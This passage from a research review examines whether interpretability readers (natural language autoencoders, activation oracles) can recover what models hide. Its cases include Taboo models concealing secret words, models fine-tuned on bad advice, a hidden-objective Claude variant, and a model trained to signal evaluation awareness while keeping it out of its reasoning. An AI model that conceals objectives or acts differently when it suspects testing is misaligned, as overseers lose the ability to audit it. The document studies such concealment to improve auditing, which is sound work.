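Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such codes in small transformers trained on artificial stories. Each story in the main version had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA described a state from a point where the first three had appeared but the last two had not. Dingeto scored reconstruction from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect:

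score = (cosine with the right state − average cosine with wrong states) / (1 − average cosine with wrong states)

A claim counted as "grounded" if changing only that claim lowered the score by more than a set threshold. By this test, a private code appears as wording that is grounded but false.

One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but its description placed Mia at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, while changing "Mia", the one true detail, lowered it by 0.01. Such codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training, including runs on a second kind of story. For the coded details, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80.

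To test whether these were private conventions, Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, whereas a reconstructor that was simply worse would have weakened the grounding of both.

Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result. Its descriptions scored 0.84, but changing a specific claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test is insensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. Other edits showed what the score does depend on:

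| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Synonyms | 83% |
| Function words masked | 85% |
| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes when they paraphrased descriptions, which would have broken any code that depended on exact wording. In the released NLA, the score depends mostly on a description's general meaning, and the details contribute little. Linear probes also had trouble finding those details in the states, so most of the false details are probably guesses.

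Depending on where it starts, training could still produce something close to a code in a model of this size. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start used only implausible statements. They reconstructed states nearly as well as normal NLAs, even though 99.3% of their statements were still implausible at the end of training. Normal training didn't favour plausibility either, since the share of plausible statements fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

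Dingeto addresses this by training the subject model itself, with small linear classifiers that keep chosen facts easy to read from its states. This removed the codes in all five runs on the artificial stories. In Pythia-160M, the share of the NLA's words that were true of the text rose from 6% to 44%, but grounded false wording remained common. The method protects only the chosen facts, and applying it to a finished model requires further training.

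### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction does not make a description a good explanation, even if the description contains no code and no false quotation. Its hypothetical example is a description that first reports that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

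1. To rebuild the state, the reconstructor only needs to know which state it is.
2. The first part may be enough to identify it.
3. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, leaves the reconstruction as good as before.
4. The reconstruction score therefore can't show that the second part is true.

If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score only to the extent that it moves the rebuilt vector closer to the original. A false account that moved the vector the same distance in the same direction would raise the score by the same amount.

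One reply is that editing NLA descriptions has changed Claude's behaviour in the predicted way. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered its rhymes, and changing "reward" to "penalty" altered its choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld answer that this evidence comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the intervention shows what the original state was. A vector carrying the content "even numbers are penalised" might change the answer much as a new instruction would, whether the original state was a belief, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards one answer.

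Their argument shows that the score can't be used to verify claims about what a state does, but not how often such claims are wrong. The test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doesn't show this either, because they removed only claims about the input text.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether readers help to explain a model's behaviour. The researchers collected many experiments on how edits affect behaviour. In one, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses, but made the mistake only once in 30 when they renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state into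 a few labelled features.

None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either of the two subject models. The overall result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Šekrst and Geld describe this gap between identifying and explaining. The test is demanding for the tools, however, because Opus had the full transcript and could often work out the cause without them. The tools supplied useful facts in some cases but misled Opus in others.

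### Knowledge that the subject does not report

The best recent evidence that NLAs add something comes from Bazzani and Mossing, who looked for information that Qwen3-8B seemed to have but could not report well when asked. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period a book was written in, and the native language of a student writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away.

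Qwen3-8B then answered each question from the document and, separately, from NLA descriptions of its states at 4 to 8 places in the document. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the request, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. The NLA therefore beat a text-only baseline, which the LatentQA reader in Li and colleagues' experiment did not.

The verbaliser might still have inferred such attributes itself rather than found them ready-made in the states. Its warm start used summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might have taught it to rebuild part of the text and draw conclusions from it. A fairer baseline would train another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summary directly from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so the documents contained clues that a better reader could use.

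In another test, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers established the truth by removing the hint and running the question again. Scores improved early in the NLA's training, then levelled off, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. They suggest that a state may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions, which would also help explain the failure to predict the effects of prompt edits.

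Longer training could also make NLAs less useful. Descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics problems improved over the first 100 steps and then got worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. Descriptions of the period of books followed the same pattern. Training may replace information that matters to an auditor with information that improves reconstruction more.

### Confidence in an answer

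If readers sometimes guess, a good confidence score would help users decide which answers to believe. Torrielli and colleagues compared five scores on the secret-word task. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, AUROC measures how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones, and the ranges cover four oracles.

| Source of the score | Calibration error | AUROC |
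|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scores for the 20 possible words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Written confidence scores were useless; Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. Scoring the possible words worked best, but it requires a list that includes the right answer, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem won't have.

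Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases but raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. They also found that yes-or-no accuracy can miss information an oracle has picked up. On one task, an oracle that usually answered "No" had an accuracy of 50%, but comparing its probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

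Agreement measures how consistent a reader's answers are, not whether they come from the state or from a guess. A reader that always inferred nationality from a name would give perfectly consistent answers. So calibration on secret words, which are hard to guess, may not carry over to questions with an obvious default answer.

### Which control tests which explanation?

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it can rule out | Readers tested so far |
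|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Supplies the text without the state | A need for nothing but the text | LatentQA readers, oracles, NLAs |
| Shuffled states | Swaps in a state or description from another input | Generic answers | NLAs; a related check on oracles |
| Untrained subject | Uses a subject with random weights | Descriptions that don't depend on what the subject learned | None in these studies |
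| Edited claims | Changes one claim and rebuilds the state | Claims that do no work; with a separate reconstructor, private codes | A released NLA; the separate reconstructor only on artificial stories |
| Planted facts | Trains the subject on something the reader doesn't know | Text inversion and the reader's own knowledge | LatentQA readers, oracles, NLAs |
| Causal intervention | Changes the state and checks the predicted behaviour | False claims about what the state does | NLAs, in a few cases |

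Shuffling detects answers that would fit any input, but it misses text inversion because the reconstructed text also changes with the input. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) runs a related check on oracles by applying the scoring criteria for one planted behaviour to models with a different one. Any apparent successes show how often a vague description would pass by luck.

The clearest gap is a test on an untrained subject. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) provides a precedent using sparse autoencoders. For an NLA, researchers could train a verbaliser and reconstructor on the states of a randomly initialised network. That network would have learned nothing, so if the descriptions still mentioned plans and suspicions, that language would have to come from the warm start or the verbaliser's own knowledge.

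Planted facts are the most direct test of whether a reader can report information it doesn't already have, but *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the results can depend strongly on how researchers trained the subject model. When a reader misses a planted fact, the fact may be missing from the state, or the reader may have failed to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that a fine-tuned oracle can fail to report a concept that probes still find in the state, so running a probe alongside the reader helps to tell these cases apart.

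To check claims about what a state does, Šekrst and Geld propose routinely using the intervention that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried on the rhyme and the even numbers. If editing a claim doesn't change the rebuilt state, the claim stays marked as unverified. If it does, the experimenter makes the same change to the subject's own state, and the subject's behaviour can then count as evidence for or against the claim.

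## Does a reader still work on a network it was not trained on?

Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is expensive, and developers keep releasing new models and new versions of old ones. Auditors would like to reuse a reader on models other than the one it was trained on. These range from a lightly fine-tuned copy of the original to another company's model, whose states must be translated before the reader can use them.

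### Fine-tuned copies of the original subject

Activation oracles trained only on an original model could sometimes name a secret word that a fine-tuned copy was hiding. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's four released NLAs also transfer to fine-tuned copies in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026). For each original model, they used 20 "Taboo" copies that each hid a secret word.

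They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the states, after rescaling every state to the same length:

activation shift = (squared distance between the two models' states) / (variance of the original model's states)

A shift of 0 means fine-tuning left a state unchanged, and a shift of 1 means it moved the state by about as much as the original model's states typically vary. The table gives the median shift and the average change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) when the NLA rebuilt the copies' states.

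| Original model | Shift, ordinary text | Change in FVE | Shift, requests for the secret word | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

The results on ordinary text are weak evidence that the NLAs read what fine-tuning had changed. An NLA that ignored the fine-tuning would rebuild each state as if it came from the original model. If the shift is unrelated to the NLA's existing errors, the squared errors add up, and FVE would fall by roughly the size of the shift, which is only about 0.1 for three of the models. On requests for the secret word, such an NLA would lose about 0.5 for Gemma-3-27B, but the real one lost only 0.045. Even Llama's NLA lost less than half the size of its shift. The NLAs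 must therefore capture much of the change, although what they capture could be the general fact that the model is playing a guessing game.

Heavier training can make an NLA useless. Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same base model as the NLA's subject, but its developers trained it further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The NLA reconstructed Qwen2.5-Coder's states so badly that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider it unusable on that model. It showed no significant loss on a version of Qwen trained lightly for a more human tone. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the activation shift before reusing an NLA. This takes little compute, but the shift predicts the loss only roughly. Llama's NLA lost 0.28 of FVE per unit of shift, while the others lost at most 0.10.

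### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has both versions of a model can run them on the same text, subtract one state from the other, and give the difference to the reader. The NLAs were not trained to describe differences, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested them on word analogies. For example, subtracting the state for "Athens" from the state for "Greece" and adding the state for "Baghdad" should give a vector for "Iraq". The descriptions named the target word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. On analogies where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the target, they still named it 77% to 82% of the time.

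They then subtracted the original models' states from the Taboo models' states on 20 unrelated prompts. For most of the Taboo models, the NLA's descriptions of these differences included the secret word at some token position. The best positions were in the system prompt and chat turn markers before the user's message. States there can't depend on what the user writes, so an auditor doesn't need a clever prompt.

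The auditor would still have to recognise the right word, because the best position varied between models and "book" and "song" appeared in descriptions of many Taboo models with other secrets. For seven Qwen models set aside for testing, a single description named the model's secret only 9.2% of the time across all positions. Training the NLA further on six other Taboo models, with a reward for naming the secret, raised this to 35.8%. The descriptions rarely named another model's secret, so the NLA hadn't just learned to list likely words. The same training raised the rate for Gemma-3-12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

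A broader aim is harder to score by looking for one word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave an auditing agent descriptions of three Qwen models fine-tuned on bad advice, and graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. The activation difference lens combines untrained descriptions of the difference with steering. The last column shows the agent's grades when it could only question the models.

| Bad advice about | Difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
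|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The NLA's descriptions usually began with the kind of text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the topic of the advice only briefly. The agent tended to treat the repeated label for the kind of text as the finding.

These models are easy to audit in one respect, because narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually readable traces. To reduce such traces, Karvonen and colleagues made half the training data ordinary chat in their own version of this test. Their oracle and the difference lens both averaged about 2 out of 5. A score of 2 means identifying the topic but not detecting that anything was wrong with the model. Karvonen and colleagues caution that realistic training changes a model in many more ways than these experiments do.

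### A belief that changes from prompt to prompt

Unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation, a model's suspicion that it is being tested may change from one conversation to the next. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They then trained it further to discourage it from mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The model put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions, but in only 0.1% when they told it in the system prompt that this was not an evaluation.

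The activation oracle was trained on the original Qwen model, so it had no information about the sign's new meaning. The researchers gave it states from before the sign appeared and asked whether the model believed it was being evaluated or deployed. They then measured how well the difference between the two answers' scores predicted the sign.

The oracle's best setting had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four collections of prompts, compared with 0.580 for the same model without oracle training at its own best setting. Both figures are somewhat inflated because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of 18 settings using the same results. The oracle's highest score, 0.716, came from a set of reasoning problems in which the prompt's first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

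Other tools did little better. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661, and the best version of the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a state will lead to, had 0.717. Since Donnelly and colleagues built every tool on the original model, the experiment can't show whether the tools failed to transfer or were weak to begin with. The information may also have been missing from the states. The best results came from a position just before the model began to reason, when it may not yet have recognised that it was being tested. Training an oracle on the fine-tuned model's own states would help distinguish these explanations.

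The sign may also have a narrower meaning than the oracle's question. The sign mostly followed cues that a prompt was a test question, such as a multiple-choice format. It had a weak negative correlation with how often the original model expressed suspicion about the purpose of a request.

### Another model through an adapter

A reader needs a translation step if the subject isn't a version of the model the reader was built from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter to turn one state from any subject into a soft prompt for a reader such as Qwen3-4B.

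1. The sender processes a text of at most 64 tokens. The adapter learns to convert the state at a chosen token into a soft prompt that makes the frozen reader reproduce the text up to that point.
2. The adapter then trains on about 950,000 questions and answers about such texts. The reader now trains too, through small LoRA additions to its weights.

To use the reader with another sender, researchers can freeze the reader, including its LoRA additions, and train only a new adapter. This is close to stitching, except that the adapter is a small attention network with about 240 million weights instead of an affine map.

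The first stage trains text inversion directly, and all the test questions are about the text. The results therefore measure how much of the text a reader can recover from another model's state, but they can't show whether the reader reports anything that isn't in the text.

The table compares readers of Llama-3.1-8B's states. ROUGE-L measures how closely a reader's answers match reference answers in word sequences, and BERTScore measures how closely they match in meaning.

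| Reader | Shared wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on Qwen's states, with a new adapter for Llama | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

Llama read itself slightly better than Qwen3-4B read it, but Llama is also twice the size of Qwen3-4B. The Qwen reader of Llama's size nearly matched Llama, and the larger Qwen reader beat it. When the subject was Gemma-3-4B, which is about the same size as Qwen3-4B, there was no clear difference between the two models as readers.

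However, another Qwen model wrote the reference answers. A Qwen reader may phrase its answers more like those references, which would hide some of Llama's advantage at reading itself.

All these readers were also poor at details. Zhao and colleagues had two language models judge samples of Qwen3-4B's answers about its own states. For factual questions, 64% to 70% of the answers at least partly matched the topic, but only 24% to 30% had even partly correct details. When one text reported that Syria had moved its security forces out of several places in Lebanon, the reader described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp to keep out Palestinians. Comparing readers at this level of accuracy gives little evidence about which would be better at precise reports.

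### What the adapter supplies

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out where its answers came from. The untrained reader did poorly without a state, especially on factual questions, and soft prompts from a random adapter didn't help. With its LoRA additions but no soft prompt, the reader did much better on questions about features such as tone or topic, because it had learned which answers were likely, but it remained weak at recovering facts and summarising the text. The full system did best on those two tasks, so the adapter must have supplied information about the particular input.

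The reader's training can carry over to a new sender. Qwen3-4B scored 0.260 for shared wording when it read its own states using LoRA additions learned from Llama's states, compared with 0.254 after full training on its own states. The ability to answer questions seems fairly general, but each sender and each layer needs its own adapter.

An outside reader can also take less compute to train. For a 12-billion-weight subject, using a 4-billion-weight reader cut one pass through both training stages from 33.6 to 14.3 GPU-hours, though the loss on held-out data was slightly higher.

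### A larger relative as the reader

A stronger reader might make up for what translation loses. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAEVerbalizer* using sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in hidden-state space. They trained Gemma-3-27B to describe its own features, then used an affine adapter to give it features from Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B.

The adapter, A(h) = Wh + b, learned by direct matching on ordinary text. A feature v is a direction to add to a state, so its translation is the difference it makes to the adapter's output:

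A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv

The fixed vector b cancels, and the adapter needs no descriptions of the smaller model's features.

Meng and colleagues compared this with training each small model to describe its own features. Each score is the percentage of descriptions that a judge model rated as agreeing with existing descriptions, which other models had written from example texts.

| Features from | Reader | Standard features | Clearest features | Clearest features early in the list |
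|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Itself | 17.6% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | 18.2% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Itself | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | 32.8% | 32.1% | 49.0% |

The large reader described the 1B model's features slightly better than the 1B model did. But the 4B model described its own features better than the large reader did, by 5 to 7 percentage points, even though the large reader had nearly seven times as many weights and had trained on twice as many examples. The models also came from one family and shared a tokenizer, which should make translation easier. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the small gains for the 1B model may not be reliable.

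### A released NLA fed with translated states

A researcher can also leave the reader unchanged and translate another model's states into the form it was trained on. Kim and colleagues did this with the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. They connected Qwen2.5-7B to their Universal Activation Bus with one new pair of adapters, used the Bus to translate other models' states into Qwen2.5-7B's space, and had the NLA describe the translated states.

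The test used passages from nine collections, including mathematics problems, film reviews, toxic comments and attempts to get round a chatbot's rules. A simple text classifier was trained to identify the collection from the NLA's descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own states, and it was right on 95.3% of new descriptions of those states. On descriptions of translated states, it scored 88.2% to 94.4% for the four models used to build the Bus and 84.9% for OLMo-2-7B, which was added later. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

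Nine broad topics are an easy test of meaning, because a description can get every detail of a mathematics problem wrong and still identify it as a mathematics problem. The classifier counts words and pairs of words, and the NLA tends to use consistent vocabulary to name the kind of text. That probably explains why the same sort of classifier scored only 79.6% when trained and run on the original passages. The NLA can't have added information about the passages, but it made the collections easier to tell apart.

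The score can miss large differences between descriptions. For one passage about medicine, the NLA described findings from a cancer prevention trial when given Qwen2.5-7B's own state. When given the other models' translated states, it described a study of ageing and cancer, a trial of prostate-cancer imaging and treatment, and a debate about cancer and diet. All four descriptions would probably count as the same topic.

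The average also includes one severe failure, on OLMo's film reviews. The classifier recognised only 6% of them, compared with 86% to 100% of the passages in the other eight collections. A probe could still read sentiment from OLMo's states in the shared space, so the information was probably lost later, either in the description or on the way into Qwen2.5-7B's space, since a map can fail on one kind of input while working on the rest.

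Swapping descriptions of closely related texts, as Lek and colleagues did with "Alice lent Bob a book", would be a much harder test of translated states. Kim and colleagues also used only models that had passed their compatibility test, so even broad topics may be lost when the states come from an arbitrary model.

### Can a model read itself better than another model can?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and others trained models to explain internal features and the effects of replacing hidden states. They found that a model explains itself better than other models can explain it. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same work also showed that readers can interpret other models. Meng and colleagues' result for Gemma-3-4B supports the advantage of self-explanation, but Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference.

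The results may differ because a copy of the subject has two advantages. It shares the subject's coordinates, and it also shares the subject's knowledge and ways of processing text. Gemma-3-4B had both advantages over the larger reader, whose adapter may have lost information. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, even a model reading itself received its states through a trained adapter, which removed most of the first advantage. The second may matter little for questions about a short text that any competent model can understand, but it could matter more for explaining what a feature does inside the model.

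Shared knowledge also makes a copy's guesses harder to detect. If a model misclassifies a sarcastic review as praise, a copy that only recovers the review from the model's state will probably make the same mistake. Its report of the model's belief will then be right, even though it never read that belief from the state. The agreement ends once fine-tuning changes the model's beliefs, as in the test with shuffled facts about invented people.

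A copy of the subject might also share its inability to describe something, or inherit its training to conceal it. Starting from the original model, as the oracles in the secret-word and gender tests did, avoids concealment learned during later fine-tuning. But a reader that starts from the fine-tuned model can still reveal hidden information. The NLA's output for the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective still mentioned reward-model biases.

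An outside reader won't inherit the subject model's gaps, but it has its own, and translating between the two models' representations adds more errors. Auditors could use both the model's own reader and an outside one, and investigate where they disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the readers had been trained on the same data. All of Zhao and colleagues' readers were trained on answers written by one Qwen model, so they could share its omissions whether they were reading themselves or another model. None of these studies measured how often a model's own reader and an outside reader make the same mistake.
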